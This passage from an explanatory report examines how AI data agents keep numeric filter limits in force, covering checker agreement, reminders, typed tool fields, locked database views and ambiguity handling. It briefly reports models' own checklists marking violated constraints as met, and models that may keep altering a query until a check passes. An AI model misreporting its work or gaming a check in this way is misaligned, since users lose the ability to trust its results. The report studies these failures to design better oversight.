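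The grouping step also hides some errors. On the invoice table, a query with a threshold of $10,200 returns the same result as a correct one, so the system puts both in the same group and never compares them. If all five queries lack the intercompany exclusion, there may be no second group to compare them with.

Li and colleagues tested DPC on 500 BIRD questions with three models. It beat a majority vote among the queries by 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. With the small Qwen model used for the detailed analysis, accuracy was 47.6% for the full system and 47.0% without the Python program. Without the call that generates test data, accuracy fell to 46.2%, below the 46.4% for a majority vote. The test data therefore seem to matter more than the Python program.

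The paper reports that DPC corrected 21.4% of the cases where the majority was wrong, but got wrong 3.0% of the cases where the majority was right. Given the overall gain, the 21.4% probably covers only questions where at least one of the five queries was correct, which would mean about a dozen correct answers gained and seven lost.

These gains are again in overall accuracy. Filter errors made up 16.7% of the cases that DPC got right and the majority vote got wrong. This share and the paper's figures for the other main error types, 41.7% and 25%, are consistent with 2 filter errors in 12 cases. One filter error was a date in the wrong format, 9/9/2019 instead of 2019-09-09, so the result is very little evidence about numeric thresholds.

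### A validation step that sends work back

*SheetBrain* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) has a model review the finished work on a spreadsheet. An understanding module first summarises the workbook and suggests an approach, such as filtering for users with a service count over 11. An execution module then writes and runs Python code. A validation module receives a preview of the spreadsheet, the reasoning, the execution logs, the user's request and the proposed answer. It uses a checklist to assess how the agent extracted and transformed the data, and whether the answer is complete and fits the request. It returns a pass or a fail with a confidence score. After a fail, the execution module tries again using the validation module's suggestions.

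Wang and colleagues added this step after an agent double-counted fish landings by including both the main rows and the "of which" rows beneath them. A reviewer that looks at the layout of the whole table could catch this error, but it might not notice an invoice missing from a long ledger, because the preview holds at most 10,000 tokens, or only a few hundred invoices.

Validation raised accuracy from 77.0% to 80.3% on SheetBench, the paper's own benchmark, and from 76.7% to 78.3% on RealHiTBench, a benchmark of complex tables. The SheetBench score covers only 61 questions, so the gain there is two questions. Both results measure overall accuracy, so they don't show whether the validator notices when an analysis breaks a numeric limit.

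### When the checker makes the same mistake

The main objection to these automated checks is that the checker may misread the request in the same way as the agent. If both read "Q3" as a calendar quarter but the user means the company's fiscal quarter, their totals will match and both will be wrong. A checker that sees the agent's reasoning, as SheetBrain's does, may adopt the agent's interpretation.

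Several studies from 2026 support this objection. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images, each time in a fresh session and without knowing which model had written the answer. The models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. A new chat with the same model is therefore not an independent check.

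Different models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 0.39 for a panel of nine. With k judges and an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

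This gives 3.5 for the ten judges and 2.2 for the nine. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate models, including models from different companies.

The same effect makes agreement between two calculations weaker evidence that their total is right. Suppose each calculation has a 10% chance of being based on a misreading of the request, and that two misreadings of the same request always produce the same wrong total. If the errors were independent, about 1% of matching totals would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.39 between the errors, about 5% would be wrong, which is half the error rate of a single calculation.

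In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, Richardson (2026) measured how well such signals distinguish correct queries from wrong ones on 800 BIRD questions. The figures below give the chance that a correct query gets a higher score than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figure was 0.61 for agreement between the results of eight attempts by GPT-4o-mini, and 0.50 for whether the query ran and returned rows. It was 0.72 to 0.78 for a separate model that read the query, and 0.82 for two judges from different providers combined.

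Checkers from different providers are worth having, but there is still a considerable risk that an answer they approve is wrong. At one setting, the combined judges accepted answers to 27% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were marked wrong, though some may have been right because BIRD's reference queries contain errors. Self-review was less useful. After one round, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 46.8%, while the model rated its confidence at 90% or higher for 99% of its revised queries.

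Using two languages, as DPC does, may not prevent shared errors. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models turn programming tasks into formal specifications, which are exact logical statements of what a program must do. In one task, 8 of 30 attempts made the same mistake and only 5 were right, so the most common version was wrong.

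Their remedy is to build two small formal languages for each task, so different in structure that the model can't translate word for word between them. The model writes the specification in both, and a program accepts it only if it can prove the two versions equivalent. This raised the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one benchmark and 42.9% on another, compared with the best alternative. The gain depended on the difference in structure, not merely on using two languages.

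Dai and colleagues point out that only the user knows the intended meaning, so no program can prove that a specification matches it. But if two routes disagree, the difference may reveal an ambiguity in the request. If they return $53,600 and $63,600, for example, the user can look at invoice B and decide whether an invoice of exactly $10,000 should count.

### Confirming the condition once

The user can settle how to interpret a limit by confirming the exact condition, and ordinary code can then test each result against it. An interface can display the condition, but a user who doesn't read SQL can more easily judge a few example invoices.

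| Example invoice | User's answer | What the answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| external, Q3, exactly $10,000 | leave out | whether the limit includes $10,000 |
| external, $12,000, issued 30 September at 2 p.m. | include | whether the whole last day counts |
| external, $12,000, issued 15 November | leave out | calendar or financial quarter |
| Q3, $12,000, customer field blank | ask accounts | how to treat a missing label |

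The user's answers also serve as tests for the checking code. A model can write that code, as long as the code gives the user's answer for every example. The code then applies the same condition to each new result, however a model interprets the original sentence. It still needs the returned rows and the original table, because a correct condition doesn't help if the agent calculated its total from other data.

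PV-SQL provides some support for this approach, because its fixed rules did better than a model that derived and checked the requirements itself. But it took those rules from the wording of the question, and no user confirmed them. None of these studies measures how many broken limits a confirmed condition would catch.

The user can also confirm a wrong condition. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, the checks before and after a query use the same company definitions, so an error in a definition can pass both. A correct condition can become wrong when the data change. If the accounts department starts labelling intercompany customers "IC", a check that excludes only the label "intercompany" will accept their invoices until someone updates it.

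## Software and interface designs that keep a limit in force

Even when the user and the agent agree on what "over $10,000" means, some part of the system has to apply that meaning to every result. That part can be the model, a formula or tool the model uses, or ordinary code the model can't change. The table lists five designs, starting with the one that relies most on the model.

| Design | Where the limit is kept | What applies it to the rows |
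|---|---|---|
| reminder before each answer | in the harness | the model |
| threshold in a labelled cell | in the workbook | a formula, which the model may have written |
| typed field in a tool call | in the call, which the model fills in | the tool's code |
| check before release | in the checking code | the model, and then the checking code |
| filtered view of the data | in the database | the database |

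### Reminders

A harness can repeat the limit to the model before every answer. Zhu and Yuan tested a version of this, called Structured State Anchoring, on conversations from StateTrack-Bench. The harness puts a labelled block with the active rule in front of each request. It also rewrites the rule as a pass-or-fail test, so "answer with exactly three items" might become "number of items = 3". If the model's answer fails the test, the harness has it try again, at most twice.

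The table shows the share of outputs at turn 12 that both followed the rule and answered the request. In the middle column, the model received only a message telling it that the rule was still active and to start following it again.

| Model | No reminder | Plain reminder | Structured State Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 65.6% | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
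| GPT-5.4 | 96.0% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 96.0% | 97.6% | 98.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gained the most, 24.4 points, and had by far the most room to improve. GPT-5.4 and Qwen each gained less than four points, which equals a single probe in the main benchmark because it has 25 probes per model at this turn. Plain reminders also fell short fairly often. They fully restored compliance in 49 of the 79 failures in the main test and had no effect in 12.

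Zhu and Yuan attribute 62% of the recovery to the repeated block, 14% to the rewritten rule, and 24% to the check with retries. These figures are probably shares of the gain, although the paper describes the 62% as a share of "lost compliance", because they add up to 100% and the full method recovered only about half of what Gemini had lost. If they hold for Gemini, the block alone accounted for about 15 points of the gain. The block increased the number of tokens by about 13%, whereas the full method increased it by 18 to 47% and more than doubled Gemini's response time.

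The block would be easy to add to a data agent, but the check would need the query or the selected rows. A program can count the items in an answer, but it can't detect from "$66,100" alone that the agent included an intercompany invoice. The block also has no effect on a model that reads the rule and still gives it too little weight, which may be why the checkpoints in DriftBench helped some models and hardly changed others.

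Repeating a rule is harmful once the user has changed it. In the 35 conversations where a user changed or withdrew a rule, models followed the old rule in 26 when the harness kept repeating it, up from one, and in none when the repeated block was updated. If a user lowers the threshold from $10,000 to $5,000, the Q3 total should rise from $53,600 to $73,400, but a harness that still repeats $10,000 could hold the agent to $53,600. The harness therefore needs a reliable way to detect changes, but Zhu and Yuan supplied the updated rule by hand in their test.

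Microsoft's *Create guidelines for a workbook with Copilot in Excel rules* describes a worksheet of standing rules that Copilot, Excel's AI assistant, follows for the workbook that contains it. Colleagues who receive the workbook also receive the rules. According to Windows Report's *Copilot in Excel Gets Smarter With Personalized Rules & Shared Workbook Standards*, a rule can depend on formulas and cell values.

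Microsoft presents the rules as a way to standardise formatting, custom functions and layout, and doesn't mention data limits. A user could still write "exclude intercompany invoices from every total" on the sheet. The wording wouldn't get lost in a long conversation, but it would only be a reminder, because the model would still have to apply the rule.

### Limits stored as data

A threshold can also be a value that a formula reads. Suppose the seven invoices are in rows 2 to 8 of a worksheet, with amounts in column B, quarters in column C and customer types in column D. Cells G1 to G3, with labels beside them, contain 10000, Q3 and external. The total is then

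```
=SUMIFS(B2:B8, B2:B8, ">"&G1, C2:C8, G2, D2:D8, G3)
```

The formula returns $53,600. If the user changes G1 to 20000, it returns $25,000, and no model has to interpret the request again. Anyone who opens the workbook can see the threshold without reading the formula, and every formula that refers to G1 uses the same number.

But a formula doesn't have to refer to G1. An agent that adds a second table may type 10000 into its formulas instead, and the two tables will agree until someone changes G1. G1 also doesn't contain the operator, so a formula with ">=" would return $63,600 under the same label. The ranges here stop at row 8, so the formula would miss an eighth invoice added below. An Excel table avoids this last problem because its references grow as rows are added. To catch the other two, a short program can list every formula that contains a typed number or an unexpected operator.

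Microsoft's most explicit advice on calculation concerned Excel's COPILOT function, which sent a prompt and some cells to a model and put the reply in the worksheet. Microsoft told users to avoid it for numerical calculations and to use native Excel formulas for "any task requiring accuracy or reproducibility". The function could return a different result each time Excel recalculated it, so two people opening the same workbook could have seen different totals. This advice is no longer current, because Microsoft's *Frontier =COPILOT function in Excel will no longer be available* (2026) gives 14 September 2026 as the function's end date.

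The current guidance covers Copilot's side pane, where the model can write formulas into the workbook. For a precise calculation in one cell, Microsoft's *Get data insights with Copilot in Excel* says "Copilot can suggest a formula and explain how it works". This is weaker than the old instruction because it describes a feature and doesn't tell users to rely on formulas. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* also warns users to avoid Copilot for decisions in sensitive areas, including finance, and to "review, edit, and verify anything Copilot creates" before relying on it.

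The reasoning behind the old advice still holds, because a native formula gives the same result every time from the same cells, and the user can read its condition. The condition can still be wrong, such as when Copilot writes a SUMIFS formula that uses the payment quarter but the user meant the invoice quarter. Microsoft's *Copilot in Excel tips* also recommends naming the columns or ranges in a request, which removes one of the choices that models often get wrong.

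When an agent works through tools, the equivalent of a labelled cell is a typed field. The tool's designer decides which limits a call can contain and what kind of value each one takes. The model fills in the fields:

```
{ "amount_over": 10000,
  "quarter": "2026-Q3",
  "customer_type": "external" }
```

A tool can take the limits as separate fields, such as "amount_over" and "quarter", and build the filter condition in its own code. The code always uses > for "amount_over", so the model doesn't choose the operator. If the designer makes the fields mandatory, a call without a quarter fails with an error. A list of permitted values can also stop the model from passing a label, such as "Q3 2026", that matches no row.

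These guarantees hold only if the tool rejects any input it doesn't recognize. The people-search service in *SilentProbe* and the database tool in *Intent Drift at SME Scale* both discarded limits the model had stated.

A typed field also doesn't catch a wrong number if it has the right type. The tool would have accepted the measles study's threshold, which was ten times too low, because 1000 and 10000 are both valid amounts. Copying the number directly from a form that the user fills in removes this risk. But the user then has to know in advance which limits matter, and a form with a field for every possible limit would take longer to fill in than the sentence it replaces would take to write.

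Companies can store definitions in a similar way, using a semantic layer. Developers define a measure such as revenue once, and every query for that measure uses the stored definition. Xu and colleagues point out that such a layer settles only the choices its developers foresaw, usually a measure's formula and what it counts. It can specify whether revenue includes intercompany invoices, but usually not how to handle a tie for fifth place when a user asks for five invoices.

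### Limits applied by ordinary code

Software can also remove the excluded rows before the agent reads the table. In a database, an administrator can create a view, a stored query that behaves like a table:

```
CREATE VIEW group_invoices AS
SELECT * FROM invoices
WHERE customer = 'external';
```

The administrator then gives the agent permission to read the view but not the original table. Even if the model forgets the intercompany rule after fifty requests, it can't add invoice D to a total, because its queries never reach that row. Let v be the view's condition and q the condition the agent applies to the view. The result can contain only rows for which

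v(r) and q(r)

are both true. The agent can therefore make the selection narrower than the view, but never wider.

The view prevents an agent from wrongly keeping rows, but not from wrongly omitting them. An agent that uses a threshold of $15,000 would still leave out invoice C. A join can also still count invoice G twice. The guarantee fails if the agent can reach the same data another way, such as through an old export in a shared folder.

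A locked filter applies a misread limit as consistently as a correct one. Suppose the user asks for "$10,000 as the cutoff" and means to exclude $10,000 itself, but the administrator writes `amount >= 10000` into the view. Every Q3 total for external customers is then $63,600. The user gets the same number by repeating the request, starting a new session or asking a different model, and a check that reads from the view also produces it. The user therefore has less reason to suspect an error than if the totals varied between runs.

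Locking too many conditions also produces new errors. If a view applies all three conditions of the invoice request, it contains only C, F and G. When the user next asks what share of external Q3 invoices exceeds $10,000, the agent finds three out of three and answers 100%. The right answer is three out of five, or 60%, but A and B are not in the view. If the user asks for a comparison with Q2, the agent finds no Q2 rows and may report that there were no sales in that quarter.

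It makes sense to lock limits that apply to a whole session, such as the intercompany exclusion, and to set the limits for a single question in the query. The harness should also tell the model which rows the view leaves out. Otherwise the model can't distinguish a quarter without invoices from one it isn't allowed to read, and an empty result may start a repair loop that changes a correct query.

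When the agent needs the whole table, code can check both the rows the agent returned and those it excluded, and withhold the result from the user if it finds a violation in either set. For a simple sum, code that can find every correct row can also calculate the total, so there is little reason to have the model do it. This check is more useful when the agent does something the code can't, such as explaining why sales fell or sorting invoices by the kind of work they describe.

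The designer must also decide what happens after a rejection. If the harness returns the rejected result to the model, the model may fix the query or may keep changing it until the check passes. A wrong query can pass if the check covers only some of the limits, so the harness should stop after a few attempts and show the user the rejected result and the reason.

The same kind of code can block an action. In the *DEPUTYBENCH* task, a payment system could refuse to approve the 86,400 because it is over the agent's limit, even if the agent tries to approve it. But if nobody has entered the lowered limit, the system will still allow payments up to 100,000, so the code, like a reminder, has to be updated when the limit changes.

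### How data assistants handle open requests

Before software can store and enforce a limit, somebody has to decide what the limit means. When a request could mean two things, an assistant can refuse to answer, ask the user which one they meant, choose one meaning, or answer for both.

Xu and colleagues read the documentation of three commercial data assistants to see how they handle ambiguous questions. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst runs a classifier on each question. If the classifier marks the question as ambiguous, the assistant suggests alternative questions instead of giving a result. Databricks' Genie asks a clarifying question if the people who set it up have instructed it to. How Microsoft's Fabric data agent responds also depends on its setup instructions. When any of the three gives a result, it uses a single reading of the question and tells the user which one. It doesn't show a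 second result for comparison unless it has been instructed to.

Stating the interpretation of a limit helps if the user knows what to look for. A user who reads "We interpreted your question as invoices of $10,000 or more" may not notice the words "or more" without having thought about invoices for exactly $10,000. The message also doesn't show that another interpretation would change the total.

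Copilot in Excel edits the workbook directly by default, but a user can choose a plan mode. In that mode, according to Microsoft's *Get started with Copilot in Excel*, Copilot writes a plan for the user to review and confirm before it changes anything. A plan is a good place to settle a limit if it includes the exact condition. A step such as "filter the large invoices" still leaves the threshold undefined.

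### Decide-Then-Answer

Xu and colleagues propose Decide-Then-Answer, a method that shows the user every interpretation with its result. It has one phase before the user replies and another after.

In the first phase, the model lists the possible interpretations of the request in one call and writes each one out as a full request. If there is only one, the model answers it in a second call. If there are more, it answers each in a separate call, up to four. The software runs all the queries, discards any that fail, and merges identical results. The user sees the first answer, with the others as alternatives.

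For "total the external Q3 invoices, with $10,000 as the cutoff", the user would see $53,600 for invoices over $10,000 and $63,600 for invoices of $10,000 or more. The user could then see that the choice decides whether invoice B, which is for exactly $10,000, is included. If the table had no invoice for exactly $10,000, both queries would return $53,600, and the user would not see that there was a choice to make. That doesn't affect a single total, but if the user saves the query for a monthly report, the choice will matter as soon as an invoice for $10,000 arrives.

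Xu and colleagues developed the method on 60 questions from AMBROSIA, a benchmark of ambiguously worded questions. They then tested it with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol on 150 new AMBROSIA questions, 90 of them ambiguous, and on 111 of their own SpecBridge tests. The table shows how many ambiguous questions or open requests got every interpretation.

| Method | AMBROSIA, Sonnet (of 90) | AMBROSIA, GPT-6 Sol (of 90) | SpecBridge, Sonnet (of 111) | SpecBridge, GPT-6 Sol (of 111) | Calls per request |
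|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| single answer | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| one prompt, several queries allowed | 26 | 18 | 64 | 47 | 1.0 |
| list the readings, then answer each | 30 | 54 | 10 | 35 | 5.3–8.0 |
| Decide-Then-Answer | 32 | 37 | 78 | 62 | 2.5–3.1 |
| Decide-Then-Answer with a wider search | 37 | 45 | 79 | 68 | 5.3–8.7 |

With results from both models combined, Decide-Then-Answer returned every interpretation more often than a single answer did, by 28.9 percentage points on AMBROSIA questions and 63.1 points on SpecBridge requests. These are the gains of 29 to 63 points reported in the paper's abstract. Each SpecBridge request has two interpretations with different results, so a single query can never return both. The single-answer baseline there is therefore zero, and the 63.1-point gain is the method's own success rate.

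A fairer comparison is with the single prompt that allows several queries. The method beats that prompt by about 14 points on AMBROSIA and 13 on SpecBridge. Much of the improvement over today's assistants therefore comes from letting the model give more than one answer, and a smaller part comes from the separate calls. The method still missed at least one interpretation in more than 60% of the ambiguous questions on AMBROSIA.

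A method that always offers alternatives would bother users whose requests are clear. Xu and colleagues therefore measured precision on clear requests, the share of returned queries that give the one correct result. Precision was 0.3 points lower than with a single answer on AMBROSIA, well within the margin of error, and 4.4 points higher on SpecBridge. The rise came from GPT-6 Sol, whereas Sonnet lost about two points. In 10 to 14% of the specific SpecBridge requests, the first call identified a choice that the wording had already settled.

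Deciding first whether a request has more than one interpretation mainly protects clear requests. The version with a wider search makes this decision first, but otherwise uses the same prompts as the older method, which lists the interpretations and answers each one. It found every interpretation about as often as the older method, and its precision was 14.3 points higher.

### Answering both readings or asking first

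A clarifying question adds a turn before the user sees any number. Xu and colleagues compared the approaches using a simulated user who has one interpretation in mind and states it in one more message if the first response doesn't include it. One in five of the AMBROSIA questions was ambiguous.

| Decide-Then-Answer compared with | Fewer user turns per 100 requests, AMBROSIA | Fewer user turns per 100 requests, SpecBridge |
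|---|---|---|
| asking a clarifying question | 35.0 | 40.8 |
| giving a single answer | 14.9 | 22.1 |

It also reached the right answer more often than clarifying questions did, by 9.1 points on AMBROSIA and 3.4 on SpecBridge, because an answer the user has already seen doesn't need a second attempt, which could go wrong. It used 1.1 to 1.5 more model calls per request.

Only 20 of every 100 requests were ambiguous, so asking about those alone would add at most 20 turns. The rest of the 35 turns saved must come from questions about requests that were already clear. Clarifying questions would look better with a classifier that flagged fewer clear requests as ambiguous.

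The simulated user also biases the comparison towards Decide-Then-Answer, because it always recognises the interpretation it means. A real user might take the first number and ignore the alternatives, or choose the number closest to the total they expected. With a clarifying question, the user at least has to decide before continuing. The researchers also rebuilt the commercial behaviours from documentation instead of testing the products themselves. As a next step, Xu and colleagues propose studying how analysts act on a reported choice.

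When a numeric limit can be read two ways, the best approach probably depends on how long each answer takes to produce and what the agent will do with it. Running two queries on an invoice table takes seconds, so the agent can easily show both totals. Asking first is safer if the agent is about to change a workbook, approve a payment or begin an hour of work based on the filtered table.

### Keeping the original request after the user chooses

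The second phase begins when the user picks an interpretation. Cortex Analyst rewrites each follow-up as a self-contained question, and the Fabric data agent rephrases every question. LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used libraries for building agents, also condense a follow-up into a new question. Each rewrite can lose a limit. If the user answers "leave out exactly $10,000", the assistant might rewrite the request as "total invoices over $10,000" and drop both the Q3 filter and the intercompany exclusion.

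Decide-Then-Answer keeps the user's request unchanged and adds the chosen interpretation as a clause. Xu and colleagues tested this on 363 interpretations with four models. Adding the clause gave the right result in 80.7% of cases, about the same as a request that was specific from the start. Rewriting the request as a single interpretation was 8.5 percentage points less accurate than adding a clause, and condensing the conversation into a new question was 10.5 points less accurate.

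The user's choice was missing from only 12% of the rewrites that got an interpretation wrong when the original wording got it right. The others had lost something else, most often a formula, an output column or a join. The added clause also did better than a condensed question on 85 real BIRD questions, getting 58.2% right compared with 47.6% for the condensed version.

This is the easiest of the paper's findings to apply, because the harness only has to keep the user's own words in the prompt, with no extra calls and no decision about ambiguity. However, Xu and colleagues tested one added choice at a time. After twenty additions, some of which replace earlier ones, the model would have to work out which limits still apply, and the harness would need the same kind of updated list that reminders need.

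### Showing which limits are in force

An interface can list the active filters next to each total, for example "Q3, over $10,000, external customers only". The software should generate this list from the query it ran, because a list written by the model offers little protection. In DriftBench, models' own checklists nearly always marked violated constraints as met.

In a spreadsheet, even a visible filter may not apply to the total. Suppose a user filters the invoice table in Excel so that only C, F and G are on screen. The formula `=SUM(B2:B8)` still returns $100,900, because SUM includes rows that a filter has hidden. `=SUBTOTAL(109, B2:B8)` returns $53,600. Code that reads the file directly normally receives all seven rows too. An interface that displays Excel's filter settings could therefore show the right limits beside a total that includes rows outside them.

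Showing row counts with a total helps the user check it. "3 invoices kept, 4 excluded" is more informative than $53,600 alone, and the user can open the list of exclusions. The counts are most useful when the user knows roughly how many rows to expect. Someone who knows the company sends about 40 large invoices a quarter will question a total based on 400, but few people would notice if it were based on 41.

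An alert can help when a limit disappears partway through a session. The harness saves the condition behind each result and compares it with the condition behind the next. If the agent drops a customer exclusion while repairing a failed query, the user could receive a message such as "customer filter removed: 1 invoice added, $12,500". This comparison needs no answer key, and the user learns of the change while they may still remember whether they asked for it.

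What the harness compares affects which changes it can find:

| Change to "over 10,000" | Compare the text of the condition | Compare the rows kept |
|---|---|---|
| at least 10,000.01, amounts in whole cents | false alarm | no alarm |
| over 10,200, no invoice in between | alarm | missed |
| at least 10,000, with invoice B in the table | alarm | alarm |
| filter discarded by the database tool | missed | alarm |

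Comparing both the condition's text and the rows it selects is better, with a milder message if only the text has changed. Neither comparison helps if the agent's first condition was wrong, since every later query will match it. An alert also has to allow for changes the user requested. If it appears each time someone asks about a different quarter, people will soon dismiss it without reading it.

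### The cost of checking

ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* reports on a 2026 survey of 270 chief financial officers. Finance teams spend 26% of the working week checking AI results, or a little over ten hours of a 40-hour week. About 96% of the officers put their own share at 10% or more, and 8% at more than half. Only 5% would give an AI-produced financial report to the board without human review.

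The survey comes from Datarails, which sells software to finance departments and has an interest in showing that general-purpose AI tools need a lot of supervision. Its findings include demand for a "finance operating system", a governed layer of data for AI to use. The figures are also the officers' own estimates. ITPro doesn't report how much time the same tools saved, so the 26% doesn't show whether they were worth using overall. That figure covers every kind of error and correction, and there is no separate figure for broken limits.

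Two other answers are more relevant to the problem of silent violations. Fifty-six percent of the officers said that colleagues had received different results from the same prompt and data. And 75% named a lack of auditability, meaning that they can't trace how a result was produced, as the main reason for not trusting AI with critical work. A saved condition, a list of selected rows and a fixed formula all make a result easier to trace, regardless of the vendor.

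The cost of manual checking rises as agents improve. If each check takes t minutes, a share p of the results break a limit, and the check finds a share d of those, then the time spent for each violation found is

t / (p · d)

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and finds 80% of the violations. If 5% of the results break a limit, a team spends 250 minutes checking for each violation it finds. If only 1% do, it spends 1,250 minutes, or about 21 hours. Reviewers who almost never find anything are also likely to check less carefully, which lowers the share of violations they find and raises the time spent per violation found.

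Checking every result by hand can still be worthwhile for a tax filing or a large payment. For routine work, code can check each result against a saved condition almost instantly, so the user's time is better used confirming that condition. For a monthly report, ten minutes confirming the condition at the start replaces two hours of checking over a year. The user has to confirm it again when the company changes its definitions or the data use new labels, and an alert for unfamiliar values in the quarter or customer column can show when this is needed.
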